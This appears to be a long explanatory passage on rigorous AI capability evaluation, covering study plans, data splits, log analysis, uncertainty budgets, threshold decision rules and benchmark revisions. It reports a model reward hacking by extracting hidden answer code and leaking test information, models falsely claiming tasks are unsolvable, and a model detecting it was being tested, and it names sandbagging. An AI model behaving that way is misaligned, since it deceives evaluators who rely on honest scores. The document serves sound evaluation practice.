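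## Written procedures and departures from them

When an evaluator finds that a model cheated on some tasks, refused others or recognised the test, they have to decide how to count those attempts. If they decide after seeing the scores, they can pick the rule that gives the result they hoped for, perhaps without noticing. Laboratories that test chemicals guard against this with a plan that a named person signs before the work starts and rules for departing from it.

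### Good Laboratory Practice

Good Laboratory Practice is a quality system for non-clinical safety studies of medicines, pesticides, food additives and industrial chemicals. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, adopted its principles in 1981 so that countries could rely on one another's test data without repeating the tests. The revised principles (OECD, 1998) define every term in the table except preregistration, which comes from academic research.

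| Term | Meaning | Example in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol, or study plan | a document that defines the objectives and design of one study | 400 questions, one model version, a prompt and grading rules |
| Standard operating procedure | written instructions for work that a study plan doesn't normally describe in detail | how to handle a provider's error messages |
| Preregistration | a dated protocol that outsiders can check, lodged before there are any results | a plan in a public registry |
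| Amendment | an intended change to the plan after the study has begun | a higher limit on the length of answers |
| Deviation | an unintended departure from the plan after the study has begun | 23 questions run with the wrong limit |

An FDA comparison shows that the OECD uses "study plan" where the US rules use "protocol". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses "protocol" more broadly, for all the operational procedures of an AI evaluation, including much of what a chemist would put in a standard operating procedure.

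The study director is responsible for the whole study, which begins on the day the director signs the plan. People can rewrite the draft freely until then, but the director must approve each later amendment with a reason and a dated signature. If the study deviates from the plan, the director records what happened, assesses how much it affects the results and takes corrective action if necessary.

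Quality assurance staff check the study but must not take part in it. They confirm that the plan has the required contents, inspect the work and compare the final report with the raw data. A small evaluation team could ask a colleague from another project to do this. The colleague would recompute the score from the stored logs and check that no run is missing.

An amendment is an intentional change to the plan, while a deviation is a departure from it that the team did not intend. Raising the limit on answer length because early runs show it is too low is an amendment. A typing error that halves the limit for 23 questions is a deviation, and the evaluator can run those questions again. A provider's unannounced update halfway through is also a deviation, but rerunning a few questions won't correct it. An engineer who knowingly skips the last 50 questions to save money fits neither definition,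 because the departure was intentional but nobody changed the plan. Comparing the plan with the logs would reveal the skipped questions.

Preregistration exists because outsiders can't check signatures in a private file. An evaluator who can't publish a protocol because it contains test questions can publish its hash and release the text later. A matching hash proves that the text hasn't changed since the hash was published. The evaluator could still file several plans and reveal only one, so the registry should show everything each evaluator has filed.

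An evaluator who follows a signed plan exactly will still get a wrong score if the answer key is wrong, so the plan's contents matter as much as following it.

### From objective to fault finding

In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

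The International Network's guidance of July 2026 builds on that draft and adds advice for outside evaluators. It covers neither agents nor the interpretation of results, although it notes that many of its practices apply to agents. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a member of the network, says in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that further guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

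Suppose a hospital asks an outside evaluator whether a model can answer pharmacists' questions about drug interactions. Under the guidance, the evaluator would work roughly as follows.

1. **Objective.** The evaluator writes down why the hospital wants the test and exactly what it should measure. A missed interaction can harm a patient, while a needless warning mostly costs time, so the score should give more weight to missed interactions. INESIA, the French member of the network, advises asking at this point which results would change the next step.
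2. **Choice of test.** The evaluator compares existing benchmarks, reads some of their items and records what each one measures. A benchmark on which all the candidate models score close to 100% can't help the hospital choose between them.
3. **Protocol.** The evaluator chooses the items, prompts, settings and grading rules. The grading should be the same for every model. The prompts may differ if the hospital wants to know the best that each model can do, but not if it wants to compare models under one fixed prompt.
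4. **Elicitation.** The evaluator tries out prompts and settings and records each change, the reason for it and its effect.
5. **Small runs.** Short runs on a few questions show whether the code works and the logs are complete. The evaluator alternates them with larger ones until the set-up is stable.
6. **Full run.** The evaluator runs the final questions with the final settings, ideally several times each.
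7. **Logs.** The evaluator keeps the complete records of both the tested model and the grading model.
8. **Fault finding.** The evaluator reads transcripts, especially of failures and odd results, records each fault and decides what to run again. The guidance treats this as work that goes on throughout the evaluation.

The guidance is too optimistic about detecting a provider that serves a degraded copy of a model. It recommends comparing results on the exploratory items with published scores, but suggests having as few as two to five of these items. Suppose the published score is 80% and the evaluator has four items. At most one correct answer would be suspicious, since a model with 80% accuracy scores that low only 3% of the time. But if a fault had halved the model's accuracy to 40%, the model would still get two or more right 52% of the time. The evaluator should make this comparison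 on the larger tuning set.

### Keeping tuning apart from the final score

The International Network recommends dividing the items into three sets that don't overlap. The evaluator studies the exploratory items closely to learn how the model behaves, compares prompts and settings on the tuning items, and uses the evaluation items only for the final score. As a starting point, the tuning set gets 70–80% of the items and the evaluation set 20–30%. With 400 questions about drug interactions, the evaluator might use 4 for exploration, 280 for tuning and 116 for the final score.

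The split prevents overfitting, which means adapting the procedure to particular items instead of the task. Choosing the luckiest of ten equally good prompts is one form of it, as described earlier. Overfitting can also happen without luck. Suppose the evaluator notices that the model overlooked grapefruit juice in three questions and adds a reminder about it to the prompt. The model now answers those three correctly, but it may be no better at spotting other foods that interfere with medicines. If the evaluator reports the score on the same questions, that score will include an improvement that pharmacists won't see.

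Holding items back for tuning makes the final score less precise. For a model that answers 80% correctly, the standard error is 3.7 points with 116 questions, compared with 2.0 points with all 400. The Network calls its proportions a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. If 100 questions are enough for tuning, the evaluator can keep 296 for the final score and reduce the standard error to 2.3 points.

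Random allocation can also split closely related questions between sets. If five questions describe the same patient, the evaluator should put all five in one set, because a prompt tuned on three of them may contain hints for the other two.

The evaluation set stops being a clean test once its result influences the prompt. Suppose an evaluator dislikes the first score on the 116 questions, rewrites the prompt, runs the questions again and reports the higher of the two scores. Even if the two prompts are equally good, the reported score will be about 2 points too high on average. A protocol can allow a second run after a fault, such as an expired password for the provider's service, but it should list such faults in advance.

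### Reading the logs

An evaluation's logs can show problems that the score alone can't, such as an expired password or a model's refusal to try. But there can be a lot to read, and UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by UK AISI, CAISI, METR and others, sets out a procedure for reading logs at that scale.

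The first steps are to define the purpose, organise the logs and read some of them by hand. The next steps are to turn the general question into specific signs to look for and build a scanner to find them. A scanner can be a simple text search or a language model given a rubric. The last two steps are to check the scanner against human labels and use its results.

Reviewers can choose the sample to read by hand instead of drawing it at random. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps, attempts that ran into a limit, and models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, researchers discovered only later that error messages showed a file path containing the word "benchmark", from which the model could tell it was being tested.

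Their worked example uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. Scores were unexpectedly low, and the transcripts showed that models sometimes declined steps as too dangerous or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed others, because the models phrased them in many ways. The researchers therefore had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. Until they clarified the prompt, this model sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of classifying the transcript.

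The scanner chose the right category for 99.0% of 400 transcripts labelled by a researcher. The paper first names GPT-5 as the scanner, but later credits this result to Sonnet 4. The researchers then noticed that some models gave up by claiming that the task was unsolvable, so they widened one definition and compared the scanner with the labelled set again. The second comparison is weaker evidence because the same transcripts had prompted the change.

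A scanner that reports only what it finds also needs a check on what it misses. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading a sample of the transcripts it did not flag. They would also prefer that people label transcripts before seeing the scanner's verdicts.

An evaluator who has found the refusals must still decide how to count them. Suppose a model succeeds in 160 of 400 attempts, refuses in 80 and fails in 160. Its score is 40% if refusals count as failures and 50% if the evaluator drops them. The first figure describes what users would get, while the second is closer to what the model can do, but only if it would have done about as well on the tasks it refused. A protocol meant to measure ability can require the evaluator to rerun the refused tasks with a different prompt.

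*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that log analysis should be expected whenever developers release a model or a benchmark. Findings about faulty evaluations are now scattered across papers, blogs and social media, so the paper calls for a public list of known problems for each benchmark. To address concerns about publishing transcripts, it suggests removing identifying details and limiting access to independent evaluators.

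### One set of runs, three time horizons

In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of software task that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts:

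| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The choice of how to score cheating can have a large effect on a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task that takes a skilled person 50 hours. It cheats in six, solves the task honestly in one and fails honestly in three. Its success rate is 10% if cheating counts as failure, 25% if the evaluator drops those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, it would probably be below 50 hours under the first two rules and above 50 hours under the third.

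Each of the three rules affects the estimate. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Dropping the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

METR already had a standard rule, so readers can compare the 11.3 hours with its estimates for earlier models. Without one, an evaluator could have published either 11 or 270 hours from the same transcripts, and outsiders could not have told whether it made that choice before or after seeing the result. Even with the rule, METR considers none of the three figures it published robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to judge that the model was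 not far beyond the state of the art.

A protocol also has to define cheating and include a way to detect it. In the invented task, if the evaluator detects only four of the six cheating attempts, the success rate under the first rule rises from 10% to 30%. The protocol should include the wording of the task, because METR believes prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator could also decide in advance when to withhold a headline figure, for instance if the model cheats in more than a fifth of its attempts at the longest tasks.

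### Whether a fixed procedure measures the wrong thing

Evaluators who look for dangerous abilities have reason to distrust fixed procedures, because they need to know the best a model can do, and finding that out takes repeated experiments with prompts and tools. New models and techniques arrive every month. A procedure written in January may consistently measure what a model can do with January's methods but not what a skilled attacker could get it to do in June.

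Elicitation requires repeated experiments. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls it "part science, part craft" and cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. UK AISI uses a protocol whose checklist includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study, preventing data leaks and reporting what failed as well as what worked. The protocol doesn't specify which prompt to try next, and UK AISI treats the more creative side of the work as a set of evolving norms.

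Evaluators can also keep the experiments on separate data. METR (2024) distinguished spurious failures, such as those a broken tool might cause, from real ones in its elicitation guidelines. Evaluators try to reduce both on a development set, which serves the same purpose as the tuning set. In the final test, they may still correct spurious failures but not real ones. An evaluator who wants a high score will be tempted to label many failures spurious. Written criteria help, as does having a second person classify the failures without knowing how each decision would change the score.

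Separate data matters more for measuring success rates than for showing that a model can do something at all. One genuine success proves that it can, even on an item used for tuning, provided the prompt did not give the answer away.

The field changes quickly. Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, pointed out that improvements in prompting have repeatedly raised performance, so a better technique could overturn a negative result. UK AISI found that giving agents more computing power changes both their measured capability and how fast the frontier seems to advance. Both findings are reasons to record the date and methods with a negative result. If someone later invents a fifth technique, "the model can't do it" may prove false, but "the model failed with these four techniques and this budget in June" will still be true.

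A written procedure also doesn't have to stay the same for long. A study plan governs a single study, and laboratories revise their standard operating procedures between studies, although Good Laboratory Practice requires them to keep the old versions. If a better technique appears while an evaluator is still tuning, the evaluator can amend the procedure to include it before the final run. If it appears afterwards, the evaluator can test the same model with both procedures and report how much of the gain comes from the technique.

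A procedure can still measure the wrong thing well, for example if it requires the same prompt for every model when the aim is to find each model's best performance. Improvising would not reliably correct this, because nobody would know how much effort each model had received. The evaluator could instead hold the effort constant and let the prompt vary. A protocol might give every model two engineers for five days and up to 40 prompt variants on the tuning set, then one run on the evaluation set. The results would still be biased if the engineers knew one company's models better than another's, but the records would show what they tried.

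The objection is strongest when there are few tasks. If a suite has only 12 tasks that take people more than a day, setting aside 30% of them for the final score provides only three or four, too few for a useful success rate. Tuning on shorter tasks avoids the problem only if the same prompts and tools also work on long ones. An evaluator who has to tune and test on the same 12 tasks should say so next to the score, and treat it as an estimate of the model's performance on tasks the evaluator has already tuned the procedure for.

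## Measurement uncertainty and decisions near a threshold

Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards if a model can solve at least 50% of a certain kind of dangerous task. The developer follows its protocol exactly, and the model passes 90 of 200 test items, or 45%. To decide whether it can say the model is below the threshold, the developer needs to know how far 45% could be from the true value, and it needs a rule for handling that uncertainty.

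### Error and uncertainty

JCGM defines error as the measured value minus a reference value. The thermometer described earlier showed 38.8 °C when the temperature was 38.0 °C, so its error was 0.8 °C. Uncertainty is the spread of values that someone could reasonably attribute to the measurand, given what they know. If the model's true rate is 48%, the developer's error is −3 points. The developer can't know this error, but it can still estimate the uncertainty.

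Part of a measurement error may be systematic, meaning it stays the same or changes predictably across repeated measurements. The rest is random. Averaging over more runs reduces only the random part, so it would not have corrected for the unfair hidden tests in the pylint task.

Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same people repeat a measurement with the same procedure, system and location within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when the location, people and system change. Suppose the developer runs its evaluation four times in one afternoon and gets 44, 45, 46 and 45%, while three outside laboratories with their own harnesses get 39, 47 and 52%. The evaluation has good repeatability but poor reproducibility. Publishing only the four afternoon runs would make the score look much more dependable than it is.

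### An uncertainty budget for one score

An uncertainty budget lists the components of a result's uncertainty and shows how the evaluator calculated and combined them. JCGM calls an evaluation Type A if it comes from a statistical analysis of measurements, and Type B if it comes from anything else, such as a calibration certificate or experience. The evaluator expresses each component as a standard deviation. If the components are independent, the evaluator combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Doubling this combined uncertainty gives the expanded uncertainty, U, which covers about 95% of the plausible values if they follow a normal distribution.

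An invented budget for the 45% might look like this:

| Component | Basis | Type | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of items and variation between runs | √(0.45 × 0.55 / 200) | A | 3.5 points |
| Grader's error rates, after correction | answers labelled by people | A | 1.5 points |
| Prompt, provider and harness | engineers expect other sensible choices to shift the score by up to 3 points either way | B | 3/√3 = 1.7 points |
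| Combined | √(3.5² + 1.5² + 1.7²) | | 4.2 points |

The 95% confidence interval that evaluators usually publish covers only the first row of the uncertainty budget, which gives U = 7 points and a range of 38% to 52%. The whole budget gives U = 8.4 points. The difference is small because the first row contributes most of the uncertainty. With 2,000 items, the usual interval would shrink to ±2.2 points, but the whole budget would still give ±5.1.

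The third row is the weakest because it rests on the engineers' opinion. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends measuring such effects by rewording prompts, changing data formats and deliberately causing technical faults. It also notes that NIST's draft already warns that a statistical analysis may leave out prompt format and the task environment.

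Leaderboard data offer another way to estimate these effects. *AI Cartography* (2026) models each score as an overall mean plus random contributions from the model's architecture, the benchmark, the submitter (a person or group), and choices about tuning and deployment. It also includes combinations of these factors, which can show, for example, whether some submitters get higher scores only with certain architectures.

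Some sources of uncertainty have no known standard deviation, such as the possibility that the model is sandbagging or that the 200 items poorly represent the real danger. Leaving such a source out of the uncertainty budget treats it as zero, so the evaluator should list it as unquantified. Weak elicitation needs particular care because it mostly makes scores too low, and a symmetric interval doesn't represent that.

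### Accuracy on these questions or on questions like them

The first row of the budget assumes that the 200 items represent a larger population of tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes this case from one in which only the listed items matter. The report uses "benchmark accuracy" for a model's performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

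Suppose that, of the developer's 200 items, the model always passes 60, always fails 80 and passes the other 60 half the time. Its benchmark accuracy is 45%. If the developer runs the same items again, only the last 60 can change the score, so the standard error is

√(60 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 200 = 1.9 points.

A different set of 200 items might contain more that the model always passes, so the standard error for generalized accuracy is 3.5 points. Running each item five times reduces the standard error for accuracy on these 200 items to 0.9 points, but it reduces the one for generalized accuracy only to 3.1 points, because more attempts don't add new items.

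Keller and colleagues use a generalized linear mixed model to separate the two kinds of variation. A simple version uses the curve from item response theory, but treats question difficulties as random draws from a population and estimates how widely they vary. That spread describes variation between questions, while the probability of a correct answer describes variation within a question, since an AI model with a 50% chance will pass on some attempts and fail on others.

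Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test). According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods, but its confidence intervals were narrower. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A leaderboard could therefore correctly show that one model did better on those questions without giving good evidence that it would do better on similar ones.

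The common practice of dividing the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, but the intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy. In the example above, it would give 3.5 points instead of 1.9.

The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables of penguins and one that asks whether arguments are logically valid. Their results on the penguin task varied less between attempts but more between questions than their results on the logic task. An evaluator who wants a more precise score would therefore gain relatively more from adding questions on the penguin task and from repeating attempts on the logic task. The Princeton researchers say the difference is also worth reporting because a developer can work on a fixed set of failures, but it's much harder to prepare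 for failures that move from task to task.

The estimated difficulties can also expose problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the difficulty for models. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or the labels are wrong.

The extra precision depends on assumptions. Evaluators can check some of them against the data, but no statistical check can establish that the questions resemble the tasks they care about. "Similar questions" has a clear meaning if someone drew the 200 items at random from a list of 5,000, but if experts wrote whatever questions they could think of, it's much less clear which population the interval describes.

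### What makes a time horizon uncertain

In March 2026, after correcting an error in its analysis code, METR examined what else could shift its time horizons. The result is close to an uncertainty budget. METR's suite has about 230 tasks in roughly 80 families of related tasks, and a model usually attempts each task eight times. If a task takes people a time t, METR models the chance that an AI model succeeds as

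P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 80% gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours when β is 0.6 and 3 hours when β is 1.

METR concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, an estimated 11 hours 59 minutes.

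| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon | Covered by METR's published interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | often a factor of 2 in either direction | yes |
| Shape of the curve | down by up to 35% for recent models | no |
| Public tasks left out | 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min | only as part of the choice of tasks |
| Noise in human task times | down by about 30%, but anywhere from 0% to 60% is plausible | no |

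METR calculates the published interval by resampling its data thousands of times, first the task families, then the tasks within them, then the attempts. The interval shows how much the horizon would change with a different selection of tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's developers wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

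The shape of the curve matters because models sometimes fail very easy tasks. With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1, the formula predicts that a model will pass a one-minute task 99.9% of the time. Even a few failures on such tasks are so unlikely under that prediction that they make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve also falls more slowly as tasks get longer, and there are no tasks over 30 hours to constrain it, so the 50% horizon gets longer. METR demonstrated this by changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, which lowered the horizon from 12 hours to 9 even though the altered record was strictly better.

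METR also tried other curves and tested each by leaving out a family of tasks and predicting the model's results on it. The best predictions came from a curve with one slope shared by all models. For Opus 4.6, that curve gives a horizon of a little over 8 hours.

About 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving them out changed most models' horizons by 5–10% but reduced Opus 4.6's by 40%, mainly because of RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had never completed. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can influence the result. Contamination could also explain it, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also did well on similar optimisation tasks elsewhere.

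Human completion times are very noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by skilled people are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. Where METR has only a researcher's estimate of the time, the factor is 4. Averaging four people's times would reduce the factor of 3 to about 1.6, but most of the longer tasks have no human attempts.

Noise in the recorded task times tends to lengthen the measured horizons of the best models. Suppose ten tasks each actually take 8 hours, but their recorded times range from 3 to 24 hours. A model that can do 8-hour work will also pass the task recorded as 24 hours, so it will seem able to do 24-hour work. Overestimates like this are especially common among the tasks with the longest recorded times.

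To estimate the size of the effect, METR added more noise to the recorded times, measured how the horizon changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. For example, if doubling the noise variance lengthens the horizon by 57%, removing the original noise should shorten it to 1/1.57, or 64%, of its original length. For Opus 4.6 this gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes on all tasks and 5 hours 20 minutes on the private ones. METR warns against taking these figures too literally, because adding that much noise sometimes had no effect on the horizon and sometimes more than doubled it.

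Some differences come from convention rather than noise. If one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, METR records the geometric mean, 4 hours, but the ordinary average is 5. Using ordinary averages would lengthen the recorded times by about 25%. METR also ignores failed attempts by people, and a faster group of engineers would shorten every recorded time. If METR makes these choices consistently, they matter little for comparing models with one another, but they do matter for comparing a horizon with a fixed number of hours.

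The components in METR's table can't be combined by squaring and adding them, because they overlap and mostly push in the same direction. For instance, the different curves agreed much more closely after the correction for noise. METR found that reasonable choices of analysis generally give results within the published intervals, though this is partly because the intervals are so wide. If a safety policy set a limit at 8 hours, Opus 4.6 would be above it by METR's standard estimate and below it on the private tasks.

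### Decision rules and guard bands

Testing laboratories must decide in advance how to treat results near a threshold. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory that states whether something meets a specification must apply a decision rule, which describes how to account for measurement uncertainty when making that judgment. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), published by ILAC, the international association of bodies that accredit laboratories, explains the options.

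Under the simplest rule, called simple acceptance, a laboratory compares the measured value with the limit and ignores the uncertainty. If the result is just inside the limit, the chance that the true value is outside it can be almost 50%. The laboratory can reduce this risk with a guard band, a safety margin between the limit and the highest result it will accept. ILAC lists several guard band sizes, and the table applies them to the developer's 50% limit with U = 7 points.

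| Rule | Guard band | Score must be below | Greatest chance that an accepted model is really over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | none | 50% | 50% |
| ISO 14253-1 (2017) | 0.83 U | 44.2% | 5% |
| Full expanded uncertainty | U | 43% | 2.5% |
| Three sigma | 1.5 U | 39.5% | 0.16% |

The model's 45% is acceptable only under the first rule. It is 5 points, or 1.4 standard uncertainties, below the limit, so there is about an 8% chance that the true rate is 50% or more. The developer can report the 45% score but has not shown, at the usual 95% level, that the true rate is below the limit. ILAC also describes a rule with four verdicts, under which a score between 43% and 50% is a "conditional pass" and one between 50% and 57% is a "conditional fail".

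The verdict also depends on what the limit applies to. A promise about a kind of dangerous task concerns generalized accuracy, because attackers won't limit themselves to the items on the developer's test. If the promise covered only these 200 items, the relevant standard error would be 1.9 points, U would be 3.9 and 45% would be low enough.

Because the same score can pass under one decision rule and fail under another, ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before any measurements. It also holds that the customer chooses the rule and carries the risk of a wrong decision. This arrangement suits a factory that sends its gauges to an outside laboratory, but an AI developer that tests its own model is both laboratory and customer, and much of the risk falls on people who did not help choose the rule.

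The developer also needs a plan for an inconclusive result. BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* sets out how to compare a result and its uncertainty with a limit, but leaves open what to do when the comparison is inconclusive. One option in the same standard, according to iTeh's *Statistical methods*, is a second stage of testing. If the developer had 400 items and the score were still 45%, U would be 5 points, just small enough. But that counts only the uncertainty from the items. If U also included the uncertainty from the grader and the set-up, the developer would need about 2,500 items to reach 5 points, so it would do better to improve the grader first. It should also plan the second stage beforehand and tighten the limits slightly, because a model with two chances to pass is more likely to pass by luck.

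### When a developer cannot rule a danger out

Some developers treat a danger threshold as reached when they cannot show that a model is below it. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. It had not established that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological risks with ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached OpenAI's threshold.

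In metrology, this approach corresponds to guarded acceptance, which requires strong evidence that something is within the limit, whereas guarded rejection requires strong evidence that it is over the limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), gives the example of a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has exceeded 100 km/h, the police should issue a ticket only when the radar reads about 107 km/h or more. A developer that applied guarded rejection to the 50% limit would add safeguards only at scores of 57% or higher. Under guarded acceptance, it would add them at 43% or higher.

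"Cannot rule out" doesn't specify how sure a developer has to be, so it is not yet a decision rule. No test with a finite number of items can exclude a danger completely. With a guard band of U, the developer rules out the danger at a score of 42%, but with a three-sigma guard band it does not. Many thresholds are described in words, such as whether a model gives a novice substantial help, and developers judge them from several tests and expert opinions. They can't calculate a guard band for such a judgment as a whole, but they can still state beforehand which results would count as ruling out the danger.

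Reducing one kind of mistake makes the other more common, unless the measurement improves. For the 200-item test, the chances are roughly as follows:

| True rate | Verdict that would be wrong | Simple acceptance | Guard band of U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | below the limit | 29% | 0.5% |
| 45% | safeguards needed | 8% | 71% |

The guard band almost eliminates the chance of missing a dangerous model, but most models with a true rate of 45% would get safeguards they don't need. With 1,000 items, that share would fall to about 12%, again counting only the uncertainty from the items. A developer that wants fewer false alarms therefore has a reason to pay for better tests. But leaving components out of its uncertainty budget is cheaper, so someone outside the developer should check the budget.

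Whether to use the guard band depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. At a score of 45%, with an 8% chance that the model is over the limit, safeguards are worth adding if missing the danger would do more than about 12 times as much harm as adding them needlessly. The ratio is surely much higher for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people. It might be lower for a threshold that concerns minor fraud, and simple acceptance could then be the better rule.

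False alarms can do harm, because safeguards against biological misuse can block legitimate researchers, and work on unnecessary safeguards takes staff away from necessary ones. If a developer can't rule out the danger for one model after another, it treats them all as having reached the threshold, and the evaluation no longer informs its decisions. The developer should then publish each model's score and uncertainty along with the precaution, so that readers don't take the precaution to mean that the model scored above the threshold.

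The calculation so far uses only the test result, but developers usually know more. OIML's guide includes a way to combine a measurement with what people knew beforehand. Suppose the trend in earlier models led the developer to expect 55%, with a standard uncertainty of 5 points. Combining that with the measured 45% ± 3.5 gives an estimate of 48.3% ± 2.9, and the chance that the model is over the limit rises from 8% to about 28%. Safeguards would then be worthwhile even if a missed danger were only three times as bad as a false alarm. The developer has to set the expected value, like the rest of the protocol, before the test.

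## Changing or correcting an instrument after scores are published

Evaluators sometimes change their tasks, harness or analysis code after other people have relied on the scores. Readers then need to know how far they can still rely on the old scores, which depends on the kind of change.

In a planned replacement, an evaluator retires an instrument that still works as described, usually because models have become too capable for it. The firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, which it overhauled in January 2026. Top models scored 50 or below on the new version, compared with 73 on the old one, according to VentureBeat, but the 73 was still correct on the old scale.

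A correction removes a fault that made the instrument work differently from its description. SciCode, one of the tests in the index, used to stop checking a program after 60 seconds, so correct but slow code failed. Artificial Analysis raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the models' answers. The earlier scores were wrong by the test's own standard, as were FrontierMath scores before Epoch AI corrected the benchmark's answers.

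Sometimes the evaluator starts measuring something else. In September, METR (2026) evaluated whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. The answer can't correct an earlier time horizon estimate, because it concerns a different quantity.

| Change | Old score | What readers need |
|---|---|---|
| Planned replacement | correct on the old scale | scores for the same models on both versions |
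| Correction | wrong | corrected scores and a review of conclusions that relied on the old ones |
| Change in what is measured | correct answer to the old question | a new name |

### METR's new task suite

A single release can add, remove and revise tasks. When METR moved from Time Horizon 1 (TH1) to Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1) in January 2026, it added 73 tasks and removed 15, which increased its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. It also revised 53 tasks, changing each one's definition, estimated human time or both.

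Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that rapid AI progress called for much longer ones. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, though only five of the 31 have times from people who did the work. These additions were a planned replacement, while the removals and revisions were mostly corrections to tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy shortcuts. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and accepts that this slightly changes what it estimates.

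The estimates for old models fell and those for recent models rose:

| Model | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

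As a result, progress since 2023 looked faster. The horizon's estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days, which raised the implied growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year.

| Models released | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using TH1 values for the oldest models |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

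The forum post *METR Time Horizons* treats faster progress as the most relevant news in the update, putting growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. But the earlier version, TH1, had already given a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, which is also about tenfold a year. The contrast therefore comes mainly from looking at a later period, and would have appeared even without the new tasks.

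The unchanged doubling time of 196 days is weak evidence that the long-term trend stayed the same. METR had no TH1.1 estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it used their TH1 values in both calculations. Since the new suite lowered both estimates for GPT-4, it might have lowered those for weaker models too, which would have shortened the doubling time.

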